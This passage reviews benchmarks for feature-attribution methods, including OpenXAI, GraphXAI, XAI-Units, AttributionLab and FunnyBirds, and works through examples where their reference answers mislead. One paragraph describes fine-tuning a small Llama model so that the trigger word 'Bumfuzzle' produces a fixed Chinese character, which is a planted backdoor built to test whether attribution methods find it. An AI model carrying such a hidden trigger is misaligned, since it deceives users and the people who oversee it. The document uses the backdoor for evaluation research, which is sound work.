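Here $\odot$ denotes element-by-element multiplication of the two vectors. By default there are 20 features and ten clusters. Each feature has a 25% chance of being influential in a given cluster, so a cluster has about five influential features. The weights lie between −1 and 1. The centre of cluster $k$ has a value of 6 on feature $k$ and 0 on all the others. Each cluster's mask is the reference answer for every case in that cluster.

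Making features independent within each cluster is meant to remove the substitutes that cause the A-B-C-D problem. If C carries no information about A, a model that uses C instead of A loses accuracy. Independence also rules out suppressors like the one at the weighbridge, which work only because they are correlated with another feature.

But the features are independent only within a cluster. Across the whole dataset, a case with a value near 6 on feature 1 almost certainly has a value near 0 on feature 2. More importantly, a model has to recognise the cluster before it can apply the right weights, and it can do so only from the ten features that shift between clusters. The mask for cluster $k$ leaves out feature $k$ three times out of four. When it does, a method that compares the input with a baseline of zero may correctly credit feature $k$ for identifying the cluster, yet be marked wrong.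 The plain gradient would usually avoid this error because a small change in feature $k$ doesn't move a case to another cluster, so the reference again favours methods that measure local slopes.

### What OpenXAI's Theorem 1 guarantees

Agarwal and colleagues support the design with Theorem 1, which states that if a dataset has independent features, well-separated clusters and a unique ground truth for each cluster, the most accurate model trained on it will adhere to that ground truth. They prove this by contradiction. If the most accurate model's top features in some cluster did not match those of the labelling process, one could construct a more accurate model whose top features did match, so the original model would not be the most accurate.

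The step from "the features match" to "the accuracy is higher" does not always hold. Accuracy depends only on which class the model predicts, while attribution methods usually explain its score or probability. Take one cluster in which the label is positive exactly when $x_1 > 0$, and let $x_3$ be an irrelevant, independent feature. A model with log odds of

$$x_1\,(1 + x_3^2)$$

classifies every case correctly, because the factor in brackets is always positive. No model can beat it. Yet at $x_1 = x_3 = 2$ the slope is 5 for $x_1$ and 8 for $x_3$, so the gradient correctly ranks a feature that had no part in the labels above the only one that did. The theorem would stand on firmer ground if the labels were random and it required the right probability for every case, since that would rule out this model.

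The theorem covers only the most accurate model, but the paper's main text extends the guarantee to "any accurate model", a much stronger claim. OpenXAI's own models classified 81.8% (logistic regression) and 90.3% (neural network) of the synthetic test cases correctly. A model could be right about 90% of the time while ignoring a feature that helps determine the labels. For example, if the labels follow the sign of a weighted sum of independent normal features, the ignored feature could supply a tenth of the sum's variance.

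The logistic regression could not adhere to the masks because it has a single coefficient for each feature, but the influential features and their weights change from cluster to cluster.

The default settings also only loosely meet the formal definition of well-separated clusters, which requires distances between cases in different clusters to be much greater than distances within a cluster. With 20 features, two cases from the same cluster are typically about 6.3 apart and two from different clusters about 10.6, only about 1.7 times as far. A model can still tell the clusters apart easily, because their centres are more than eight standard deviations from one another.

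None of these problems affected OpenXAI's published ground-truth scores, because those scores do not use the masks. The paper gives a reason to trust the masks but does not test attribution methods against them. Agarwal and colleagues instead compared attributions with the coefficients of the logistic regression on both the synthetic and the real datasets. For the neural network, they reported only removal and stability scores. On the synthetic data, the network's prediction gap on important features was 0.117 for LIME, 0.116 for the plain gradient, 0.092 for SHAP and 0.053 for random scores.

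Using the masks would still leave out the hardest cases, those with correlated features. Independent features make it easier to know the right answer, but attribution methods differ most when features are correlated, judging by XAI-Bench's falling scores at high correlations. Users can add correlation within SynthGauss's clusters, but the theorem then no longer applies. A good score on the default data is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a loan model in which income, age and savings all rise together.

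### GraphXAI's planted motifs

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues designed ShapeGGen, a generator included in GraphXAI, to avoid redundant answers, trivial answers and weak networks. It starts with many copies of a motif and attaches more nodes to each copy, preferentially connecting them to nodes that already have many connections, as happens in many real networks. It then links the pieces so that every node has between one and $K$ motifs in its immediate neighbourhood. A node's label is the number of those motifs minus one. The standard dataset, SG-Base, uses a house as the motif and has two classes and more than 10,000 nodes.

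Each node also has 11 features, like the attributes of a person in a social network. The generator draws four of them from distributions that depend on the node's label and fills most of the rest with noise. It produces three reference answers: the nodes in motifs, the edges in motifs and the informative features.

The informative features bring back the problem that the design was meant to solve. The generator makes them from the label, so a network can predict the label partly from these features without counting any motifs. Agarwal and colleagues provide a setting that makes the task easier for a classifier trained on the node features alone. A correct attribution for a network that relied on the informative features could give the motif little importance.

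The node reference is also broader than the labelling rule. The label depends on motifs that touch a node's immediate neighbourhood, but the published definition marks motif nodes anywhere within the network's reach, which is three steps for a three-layer network. A method loses points for leaving out a motif three steps away, even if that motif has no effect on the label.

The GraphXAI experiments tested eight attribution methods, keeping the top 25% of nodes, edges or features from each. Besides overlap with the reference (GEA), they measured unfaithfulness by running the network on the retained part alone:

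$$\mathrm{GEF} = 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(f(S)\,\|\,f(S'))}$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities for the retained part $S'$ are from those for the full neighbourhood $S$. A score of 0 means that the prediction did not change. The results for nodes in SG-Base were:

| Method | Overlap with reference (higher is better) | Unfaithfulness (lower is better) |
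|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.222 | 0.452 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.194 | 0.557 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.557 |
| Plain gradient | 0.193 | 0.392 |
| Random | 0.148 | 0.579 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.142 | 0.545 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.133 | 0.541 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 |

SubgraphX, which searches for connected groups of nodes that matter to the prediction, clearly leads on both scores. The agreement makes its lead more convincing, since unfaithfulness does not use the reference. But SubgraphX has an advantage on this dataset, because the reference consists of connected groups.

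Integrated Gradients, PGMExplainer and GNNExplainer, at the bottom of the table, found less of the reference than random scores did, but the nodes they chose preserved the prediction slightly better. The methods may have been poor at finding the motifs, or they may have partly identified other nodes that the network relied on, perhaps because those nodes had informative features. The overlap score cannot distinguish these possibilities.

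Agarwal and colleagues also report that the methods fail on larger motifs. Unfaithfulness was about 60% lower when the motif was a triangle than when it was a house. The fixed limit of 25% could explain part of this difference. In a neighbourhood of 12 nodes, a method may keep only three, which is enough for a triangle, but even a perfect ranking would leave out part of a five-node house. The triangle dataset also had a weaker link between node features and labels, so motif size was not the only difference.

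Attributions were about 56% more faithful when connected nodes had similar features than when they had dissimilar ones. When the methods scored node features instead of nodes, the best method, the plain gradient, was only 0.001 better than random on unfaithfulness. Most methods also poorly reflected whether a network's predictions depended on a protected feature, such as gender.

GraphXAI also includes real molecules. For MUTAG, the library keeps only 1,768 of the original 4,337 molecules, those whose labels match whether they contain any of a chosen set of toxic groups. This removes molecules whose labels those groups can't explain, but a network may still identify toxic molecules by other features that tend to accompany the groups. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) offers real molecules with known reasons for their labels and finds limitations in existing explanation methods for graph networks. Its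 molecules are more realistic than planted house motifs, but the known reasons are still data ground truth until someone shows that the network uses them.

### Planted signals in time series

The package xaitimesynth (2026) uses the same type of reference for time series. It generates synthetic series for testing attribution methods, along with a mask that marks where it placed the signal. The mask gives the signal's exact location, but by itself it does not show which part of the series a classifier uses.

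Suppose each series has 100 time steps of noise, and the generator adds a bump to steps 41 to 60 in one of two classes. A network might respond only to the rise over the first three steps of the bump. A correct attribution would then mark only three of the 20 reference steps and get an overlap of 0.15.

The network could even ignore the bump completely. People often subtract the average from each series before training, which makes its 100 values add up to zero. The sum over the bump is then the negative of the sum over the other 80 steps, so a classifier that adds up only those 80 steps will be just as accurate as one that adds up the 20 steps of the bump. A correct attribution for the 80-step classifier would lie entirely outside the mask and score zero.

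## Synthetic data paired with hand-built models

In the time-series example, the mask can be wrong because the trained classifier may rely on the 20 steps of the bump or on the other 80. A researcher can rule this out by setting the classifier's weights by hand. If only steps 41 to 60 have nonzero weights, the model uses the same features that determined the labels, so data ground truth and model ground truth coincide.

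Guidotti (2021), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, generates synthetic transparent classifiers on this principle. The designer knows the reason for every decision in advance and can compare it with a method's explanation. Brandt, Raatjes and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, point out that Guidotti's image classifier is linear. This is a drawback because several attribution methods give the same ranking on any linear model.

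XAI-Units, the 2025 toolkit by Lee and colleagues, uses hand-built neural networks instead. It borrows the idea of a unit test from software engineering, where programmers check one small piece of code on an input whose correct result they know. Each network has one kind of behaviour that an attribution method might handle incorrectly, and comes with a generator of matching data on which the network makes no errors.

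### The test units

The units for tabular data are as follows:

| Unit | What the hand-built network does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted features | Multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results | Squared error against a reference |
| Conflicting features | Lets a yes/no feature cancel a continuous one | Squared error against a reference |
| Interacting features | Gives a continuous feature one of two weights, depending on a yes/no feature | Squared error against a reference |
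| Pertinent negatives | Changes its output when certain features are zero | Squared error against a reference |
| Boolean AND and OR | Applies the rule to inputs of 1 (true) and −1 (false) | Squared error against a reference |
| Uncertainty | Ignores features that add the same amount to every class | Attribution given to the ignored features |
| Shattered gradients | Has points where its slope jumps | Stability of the attribution |

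Most of the references come from ablation, which sets a feature to a baseline of zero and records the change in output. For a weighted sum, removing feature $i$ changes the output by $w_i x_i$, so Akhavan Rahnama prefers $w_i x_i$ as the reference for logistic regressions.

For the Boolean units, the reference attribution compares the input with one that gives the opposite result (all true or all false), because zero is not a valid input. It divides the change in output equally among the features that differ. If an AND rule has one false input, the whole change is attributed to that input. Users can also build a network for any other Boolean formula, but XAI-Units has no reference attributions for those networks and scores attributions for them by infidelity.

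### A cancelled feature, worked through

*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with XAI-Units, has a convenient example of a conflict. A unit in a diagnostic network estimates the risk of a heart attack from two symptoms:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.9\,x_1 - x_2)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Chest pain ($x_1 = 1$) raises the risk of a heart attack, but pain that gets worse with breathing ($x_2 = 1$) lowers it. A patient with both symptoms gets an output of zero.

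For a continuous feature $x$ and a feature $c$ that cancels it, the XAI-Units appendix defines the reference as

$$\mathrm{FA}_x = M(x, 0) - M(0, 0), \qquad \mathrm{FA}_c = M(x, c) - M(x, 0)$$

where $M$ is the model's output and all other features keep their values. Applied to the patient, chest pain gets $0.9 - 0 = 0.9$ and the breathing symptom gets $0 - 0.9 = -0.9$.

Gradient times input gives both symptoms a score of zero, because the ReLU's input is negative and its slope is therefore zero. Integrated Gradients also gives both a score of zero, because the quantity inside the ReLU is $-0.1t$ along the straight path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. This is never positive, so the slope is zero along the whole path. A doctor who read these scores would conclude that neither symptom mattered.

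Shapley values reveal the conflict, but at only half its size. Chest pain contributes 0.9 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The breathing symptom gets −0.45. The mean squared error is 0.81 for the gradient methods and about 0.20 for exact Shapley values. The error for exact Shapley values cannot reach zero here because the reference uses only one of the two orders.

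### Hand-built and trained networks compared

Lee and colleagues ran seven versions of common attribution methods on their hand-built networks and on networks trained on the same data. The trained networks had three hidden layers of 100 units. Each dataset had ten features, plus ten cancelling ones in the conflict unit, with 2,600 cases for training and 1,000 for scoring the attributions. They repeated everything five times with new random models. These are the average errors on two of the units (lower is better):

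| Method | Conflict, hand-built | Conflict, trained | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| LIME (linear regression) | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
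| LIME (lasso) | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.093 |

Methods generally did worse on the trained networks. Lee and colleagues expected this, because a trained network makes errors and may not follow the rule behind the reference. Surprisingly, all three gradient-based methods did much better on the trained networks for the conflict unit.

In their explanation, a conflict in the hand-built network switches off the ReLU, so the hidden unit's gradient is zero and both features get a score of zero. This fits the identical 0.175 for all three methods. They suspect that many neurons in a trained network jointly represent the conflict, so fewer of the gradients vanish. Shapley sampling tries different combinations of features and does not depend on gradients, so its error is similar on both kinds of network.

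A small example supports this explanation. The following network has the same output as the diagnostic unit whenever $x_1$ is between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ is either 0 or 1:

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.9\,x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.9\,x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

For the patient with both symptoms, the two terms are 0.9 each, so the output is again zero. But both ReLUs are now active, and Integrated Gradients gives the symptoms 0.47 and −0.47. Its mean squared error falls from 0.81 to 0.18, close to that of the exact Shapley values. Gradient times input gives 0 and −1, which reduces its error to 0.41. XAI-Units shows the same order on trained networks, with Integrated Gradients close to Shapley sampling and gradient times input noticeably worse.

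So two networks can apply the same rule to every valid input and still get different scores from a gradient-based method. The hand-built conflict unit tests one particular implementation of the rule. Shapley sampling's threefold advantage over Integrated Gradients on that unit disappears on the trained networks, where the errors are 0.068 and 0.060, with standard deviations of about 0.02.

KernelSHAP's high error (0.470, compared with 0.055 for Shapley sampling) is more likely to come from sampling too few of the many subsets of 20 features than from using a linear model to approximate a nonlinear one, which is Lee and colleagues' explanation. KernelSHAP weights its samples so that the linear model's coefficients equal the Shapley values once it has covered every subset of features, however nonlinear the network is. It therefore estimates the same quantity as Shapley sampling.

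### References that depend on the order

The gradient-based methods have a perfect score on the hand-built interaction unit, and Shapley sampling does not. Here the definition of the reference matters more than the quality of the methods. Suppose the weight of an applicant's salary $x$ in a credit score is 1 for young applicants ($c = 0$) and 3 for older ones ($c = 1$). An older applicant with $x = 2$ gets an output of 6. The appendix defines the reference for this unit as

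$$\mathrm{FA}_x = M(x, c) - M(0, c), \qquad \mathrm{FA}_c = M(0, c) - M(0, 0)$$

which gives 6 to salary and 0 to age. Yet changing the applicant from old to young would reduce the output from 6 to 2.

The formula adds the yes/no feature first and the continuous one second, the reverse of the order in the conflict unit. In the conflict unit's order, salary would get 2 and age 4. Exact Shapley values average the two orders and give salary 4 and age 2, so XAI-Units always scores them as wrong on this unit.

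Integrated Gradients matches the reference on the hand-built network, presumably because the network switches weights almost immediately along the path from zero. In a network that changes the weight smoothly, as in $f = x(1 + 2c)$, Integrated Gradients gives 4 and 2, as do the Shapley values. That may be why its error rises to 0.084 on the trained networks, compared with 0.074 for Shapley sampling.

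The unit for pertinent negatives has a more basic problem, which is that it penalizes the behavior it is meant to encourage. Lee and colleagues motivate it with a heart rate of zero, which is highly informative about a patient, and want methods to give such a feature a non-zero score. But their published reference is the change in output when the feature is set to zero. If the feature is already zero, the reference is also zero, and a method that gave it a non-zero score would lose points. Gradient times input does score badly on the unit, with an error of 11.899 on the hand-built networks, against 0.000 for Integrated Gradients. That error must come from features with non-zero values, though, because gradient times input also gives zero to any feature whose value is zero.

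Lee and colleagues write that their design avoids the problem of assigning blame for a bad score. Building the network by hand does remove the doubt about what the model computes, but someone still has to decide how to divide the credit when features cancel or interact. A method can therefore score badly because of that decision, and a different decision would change the ranking of the methods.

### A fault in a popular library

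The uncertainty unit avoids that difficulty. Some of its features add the same amount to the logit (raw score) of every class. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, depends only on the differences between logits, so these features cannot affect the prediction, and almost any definition of importance should give them zero. The mask error is the mean squared attribution they receive.

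DeepLIFT, as implemented in the widely used attribution library Captum, had a mask error of 62.9 on the hand-built networks, with a standard deviation of 80.5 over the five trials. All the other methods had an error of 0.000. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to the library. DeepLIFT's inventors suggest explaining the logits and then normalising by subtracting each feature's average contribution over all classes, so a feature that adds 5 to every logit ends up with a contribution of zero. Captum normalised only when it explained the probabilities, not the logits. Switching to the logits reduced the error to 0.991, and adding the normalisation reduced it to 0.000.

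On the trained networks, the same faulty default had a mask error of only 0.002, so a benchmark limited to trained networks would probably have missed the bug. This is the paper's best argument for hand-built models. The mask error can't replace the other scores, because a method that returned zero for every feature would have a perfect mask error.

### Images and text

XAI-Units has no hand-built networks for images or text. Its image generator places geometric shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, and the reference region is the shape plus a narrow border around it. In the balanced version, every combination of shape, colour and background is equally common. In the imbalanced version, some shapes appear more often on certain backgrounds, so a network can use the background as a clue.

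Lee and colleagues generated 3,000 images for each version and trained two kinds of network with five random seeds. One was a convolutional network, which builds up its view of an image from small neighbouring areas. The other was a vision transformer, which can relate any patch of the image to any other from the start. These are the shares of attribution that fell on the shape:

| Method | Convolutional, balanced | Convolutional, imbalanced | Transformer, balanced | Transformer, imbalanced |
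|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.944 | 0.522 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Gradient times input | 0.955 | 0.497 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.949 | 0.531 | 0.675 | 0.491 |

The drop on imbalanced images is consistent with the networks having learned to rely on the background. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer scores lower on balanced images because it lacks the convolutional network's built-in preference for local features. The transformer may use more of the background, or the attribution methods may work less well on transformers. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, because the networks are trained and we don't know which features they use. Moving each shape to a new background and checking whether the prediction changes would help.

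The text unit plants a rule in a language model by fine-tuning it. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to respond to any prompt containing the word "Bumfuzzle" with a single Chinese character and to behave normally otherwise. A second version learned the rule more aggressively, at the cost of its other abilities. It solved only 8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with about half for the original. Both versions responded correctly to the trigger word every time. The scores below compare the attribution on the trigger word with the positive attribution in the prompt, and 1 is the best result:

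| Method | Ordinary version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The ranking is the same for both models. Feature ablation removes one word at a time and records the change in output, which gives it an advantage when a single word determines the response. Integrated Gradients came last. Lee and colleagues think this may be because it follows a straight path from the baseline, and the intermediate points on that path don't correspond to words.

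The low scores on the ordinary version are harder to interpret, because fine-tuning guarantees how the model responds to the trigger word but not how it computes that response. Other words in the prompt may also raise or lower the probability of the Chinese character, and a correct attribution would then give those words nonzero scores.

### A network that counts coloured pixels

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind Saliency-Bench, built an image classifier by hand in *AttributionLab*. They first showed why designing the data is not enough. They trained a network on two images, one with a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the edge, the other with two round objects in similar positions. The network classified both correctly. It was still always right when shown only the objects at the edge, but it did no better than guessing when shown only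 the central ones. Two images are too few to show how often this happens.

Their hand-built network finds the most common colour among four patches on a dark grey background. Its basic component checks whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big)$$

For $i = 4$, an input of 6 gives $2 - 1 = 1$ and an input of 4 gives 0. Subtracting $I_{>5}$ from $I_{>4}$ gives a detector that responds only to 5. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, identify an exact colour. Convolutional layers then count the pixels of each colour, and a softmax turns the counts into probabilities. The reference is 1 for pixels of the winning colour, −1 for pixels of the other three colours and 0 for the background.

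Zhang and colleagues compared attributions with this reference using an F1 score, with 0.5 as the pass mark. LIME failed with one program for dividing the image into segments, passed with a second and passed comfortably with a third. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Its attributions explained the probabilities after the softmax, which Captum's DeepLIFT handles incorrectly. If Zhang and colleagues used Captum's version, this fault may have contributed to the wrong signs.

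Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline, $(0, 0, 0)$, and passed with the true background colour, $(20, 20, 20)$, although the two colours look almost identical to a person. When the baseline is the true colour, background pixels do not change along the path from baseline to input, so Integrated Gradients must give them a score of zero, which is also their reference value. With the black baseline they do change, and they received random positive and negative scores. Occlusion showed the same dependence on the baseline.

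The network also has a mode that imitates the unpredictable behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. Extra channels switch on when a pixel has any colour that is not in the design, and they disturb the count through random connections. This made it possible to measure how much out-of-distribution inputs distort removal tests. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by their F1 score for positively contributing pixels and calculated the rank correlation with three removal tests:

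| Removal test | With the disturbance | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in output follows the sum of their scores. Each correlation is very uncertain because there were only eight methods, but all three tests agreed less with the reference when unfamiliar colours disturbed the network, as critics of removal tests would predict. Insertion had a correlation of only 0.42 even without the disturbance, so unfamiliar inputs don't fully explain its disagreement with the reference.

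The reference may be part of the explanation. It gives every pixel of the winning colour the same full score, but removing one pixel usually has almost no effect on the probability. If the winning colour leads by 20 pixels, its probability is within a hundred-millionth of 1. Most single pixels will therefore appear irrelevant in a test based on changes in probability, although all of them count towards the total.

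### Networks built from logical rules

Brandt and colleagues built a convolutional classifier from logical rules. Its first four layers recognise small patterns, called concepts, and three more layers classify the image by which concepts appear where. One class requires a concept in a particular position, another requires a concept in exactly one of two positions, and a third requires its absence from four positions. The researchers derived the reference by tracing influence back from the output through the rules to the pixels.

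They tested 14 methods, scoring each from 0 to 1 with a measure that combines precision and recall and accounts for sign. Integrated Gradients scored highest at 0.94, followed by gradient times input at 0.90. SmoothGrad scored 0.67, Grad-CAM 0.46, KernelSHAP 0.44 and LIME 0.41. SmoothGrad had a precision of 0.70 on pixels that raised the class score but only 0.47 on pixels that lowered it, and guided backpropagation had a similar imbalance.

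The top two methods rank highly partly because of how the reference is defined. When a concept raises the class score, the reference multiplies the detector's weights by the pixel values, as gradient times input does. Brandt and colleagues note that darkening pixels, as Integrated Gradients does, is ideally suited to classes that require a concept to be present but unsuited to classes that require it to be absent.

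Grad-CAM highlighted every copy of a concept in the image, even when only the copy in one position affected the class. For the class that needs a concept in exactly one of two positions, only DeconvNet, KernelSHAP and LIME marked the concept that had to be missing, and they marked it only partly. No method fully explained a prediction that depended on four positions being empty. Gradients tend to vanish at a unit that is switched off, so they can't trace the reason for the prediction back to the pixels.

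The experiment also provides evidence about removal tests. RISE, which estimates importance by covering random parts of the image, scored only 0.44 against the reference, and its maps appeared to be shifted for reasons Brandt and colleagues could not find. Yet its deletion score was the same as that of Integrated Gradients (0.13), and its insertion score was slightly better (0.94 versus 0.92). All 14 methods had deletion scores between 0.13 and 0.18.

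A follow-up from August 2026, *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, in proceedings dated 2027), extends the design to hand-built vision transformers. It again finds that attribution methods highlight irrelevant copies of a concept, misrepresent nonlinear rules and fail to explain predictions based on a concept's absence. These failures are therefore not limited to one hand-built network, although the two papers share three authors.

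### Whether failures carry over to trained networks

Zhang and colleagues treat hand-built networks as a way to find counterexamples. A method's supporters usually claim that it works for a whole class of models, such as all convolutional classifiers. Failing a test on one model in the class is enough to refute that claim, though passing on one proves little.

This logic is sound if the hand-built network belongs to the class of networks that people care about. One version of AttributionLab's network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, comparable to a small trained classifier. But its detector for the orange colour $(255, 127, 0)$ does not respond to $(255, 127, 1)$, which no person could distinguish from it. A trained classifier would normally treat the two almost identically. A method could fail on such abrupt detectors and still work well on every network trained to recognise photographs.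 Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully resemble a trained one.

Conflicts are easier to defend as a realistic test. Dejl and colleagues found that, on average, 49% of the neurons in the trained multilayer perceptrons they examined took part in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect. That figure does not measure how much the neglected conflicts affect the attribution for the whole network. XAI-Units' results suggest the effect is smaller in trained networks than in hand-built ones.

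The choice of baseline also limits what we can conclude from the rankings. XAI-Units measures most of its reference scores from zero, which favours methods that do the same over methods that start from the average. In the earlier example $f = 3a + b$, where $b$ equals its average of 2, a method that started from the average would lose points for giving $b$ a score of 0 instead of 2. Lee and colleagues defend zero as a value that people typically consider neutral, which is reasonable for features centred on zero but not for a heart rate.

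They give three replies to the objection that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones: only a synthetic model can guarantee the expected behaviour, their units reproduce situations from real applications, such as conflicting symptoms, and the trained networks in the toolkit show how methods behave under looser conditions.

A benchmark needs only model ground truth, which XAI-Bench obtains for trained networks by computing their Shapley values, so the first reply is correct only if the aim is to make data and model ground truth coincide. The second reply is weaker, because the networks $f$ and $g$ reproduce the same medical situation and still get different scores from Integrated Gradients. The trained networks are a useful check, but XAI-Units scores them against the rule that made the data, and on the conflict unit their predictions had a mean squared error of 0.160.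 The ablation formulas need only a model's outputs, so one could apply them to the trained network itself to get a reference that describes that network, including its mistakes.

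## Synthetic objects whose parts can be removed cleanly

Removing part of a photograph leaves a hole that the network has never seen before. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this by using computer-generated birds, which can be drawn again without a part such as the beak, showing whatever was behind it. It also trains the network on birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is a familiar input. The change in the trained network's output when a part is removed can then serve as the reference for judging attributions.

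### Rendering, training and removal

Each bird has a plain body and five parts. Hesse and colleagues modelled 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 6 kinds of wings, 4 kinds of feet and 9 tails, which allow 2,592 different birds. They picked 50 of these at random as the classes. The program attaches the parts to the body and varies the viewpoint, the lighting and the objects in the background. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly, and three standard networks classified 98% to 100% correctly.

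In half of the training images, the program removes up to five parts at random. An incomplete bird can fit several classes, so the training target divides the probability equally among all classes that have the remaining parts. If four classes fit, each gets 0.25.

To measure the importance of part $i$ in a test image, the experimenter renders the same scene without it and runs the network on both versions:

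$$g_i = f(x) - f(x \setminus i)$$

Here $f$ is the logit of the bird's class. If the logit is 9 for the complete bird and 6 without the tail, the tail has an importance of 3. Every attribution method is compared with the same five numbers from the same network, whereas remove-and-retrain needs new networks for each method.

Most attribution methods score pixels, so Hesse and colleagues add up the scores inside each part to get five numbers $w_i$. Their single deletion score (SD) is based on the rank correlation $\rho$ between these sums and the measured importances, averaged over $N$ images:

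$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho\big(w^{(n)}, g^{(n)}\big)$$

A perfect ranking gets 1, a reversed ranking gets 0, and an attribution unrelated to the network gets about 0.5.

### How the methods scored

These are the single deletion scores for four methods on three networks. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
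|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Gradient times input is barely better than chance on all three networks. On ResNet-50 the other methods are not much better, and they rank differently than on the other two networks. Integrated Gradients leads on ResNet-50 by 0.03, which is not much more than the 0.022 change in its score when Hesse and colleagues trained that network a second time.

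Hesse and colleagues name Integrated Gradients as the best general-purpose method on average. They base this on an overall score that combines single deletion, completeness (whether the attribution marks the parts needed for the prediction) and contrastivity (whether attributions for two different classes highlight the parts belonging to each). Integrated Gradients did very well on contrastivity, scoring 0.91 to 0.98. But only single deletion compares attributions with the sizes of the measured effects, and on that measure Integrated Gradients averages 0.64 over the three networks, behind Grad-CAM at 0.67 and RISE at 0.69.

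The completeness scores were generally much higher than the single deletion scores, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that methods are better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because the threshold for counting a part as important is chosen to give the best balance between the completeness scores, while the single deletion score isn't tuned in this way.

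Hesse and colleagues set LIME's single deletion score to 0 because they treated its output as a map of important and unimportant pixels, which they decided cannot rank parts. The score therefore does not mean that LIME ranked the parts backwards. LIME's linear model does have weights, and using them to rank the parts could have given it a measured score.

The conversion mattered even more for ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing patches of it with prototypes learned from the training images. Its published single deletion score was 0.24, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of −0.52. A useless explanation would have scored about 0.5, so a score this low should have raised suspicion. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) found an error in the released code, which they report in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*.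 Correcting it raised the score to 0.75, and replacing the bounding boxes around matching patches with the more precise similarity maps from which they are derived raised it to 0.83. The original finding that ProtoPNet ranks parts poorly was therefore wrong, although ProtoPNet's contrastivity remained low, at 0.56 with boxes and 0.64 with maps.

The benchmark is still in use. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the faithfulness tests for a new method that explains images through concepts such as "yellow beak".

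### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the design to three other kinds of data in September 2026. They kept the formula for $g$, but removing a part means something different for each kind.

The binary images show the birds as white silhouettes on a black background. Some classes looked the same without colour, which reduced the number of classes from 50 to 47. Parts are removed by setting their pixels to black, which works for a tail that sticks out from the body. But an eye inside the outline is already invisible in a silhouette, so blackening it would leave a hole in the head that a bird without eyes would not have.

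For time series, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trace the outline of the silhouette and record the distance of each point from the centre, giving a series of up to 1,251 steps. To remove a part, they delete it from the image, trace the new outline and measure distances from the original centre. They say that keeping the centre fixed ensures that each time step refers to the same place on the bird. It keeps the distances comparable, but the steps can still shift. If the tail takes up steps 401 to 600 and the outline without it needs only 50 steps there, everything after the tail moves 150 steps earlier. The value of $g$ is still the effect of the missing tail on the classifier, but removing the tail also changes the series outside the segment to which that effect is attributed.

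The tables have three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A row is positive if

$$0.5\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\big) + 0.25\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\big) + 0.125\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\big) > 0.6$$

Here the intervention lowers a feature by a single step instead of removing it. This avoids choosing a baseline and always produces a valid row. Only about a million rows are possible, and the network was trained on roughly four million cases, so its training data probably included almost all of them.

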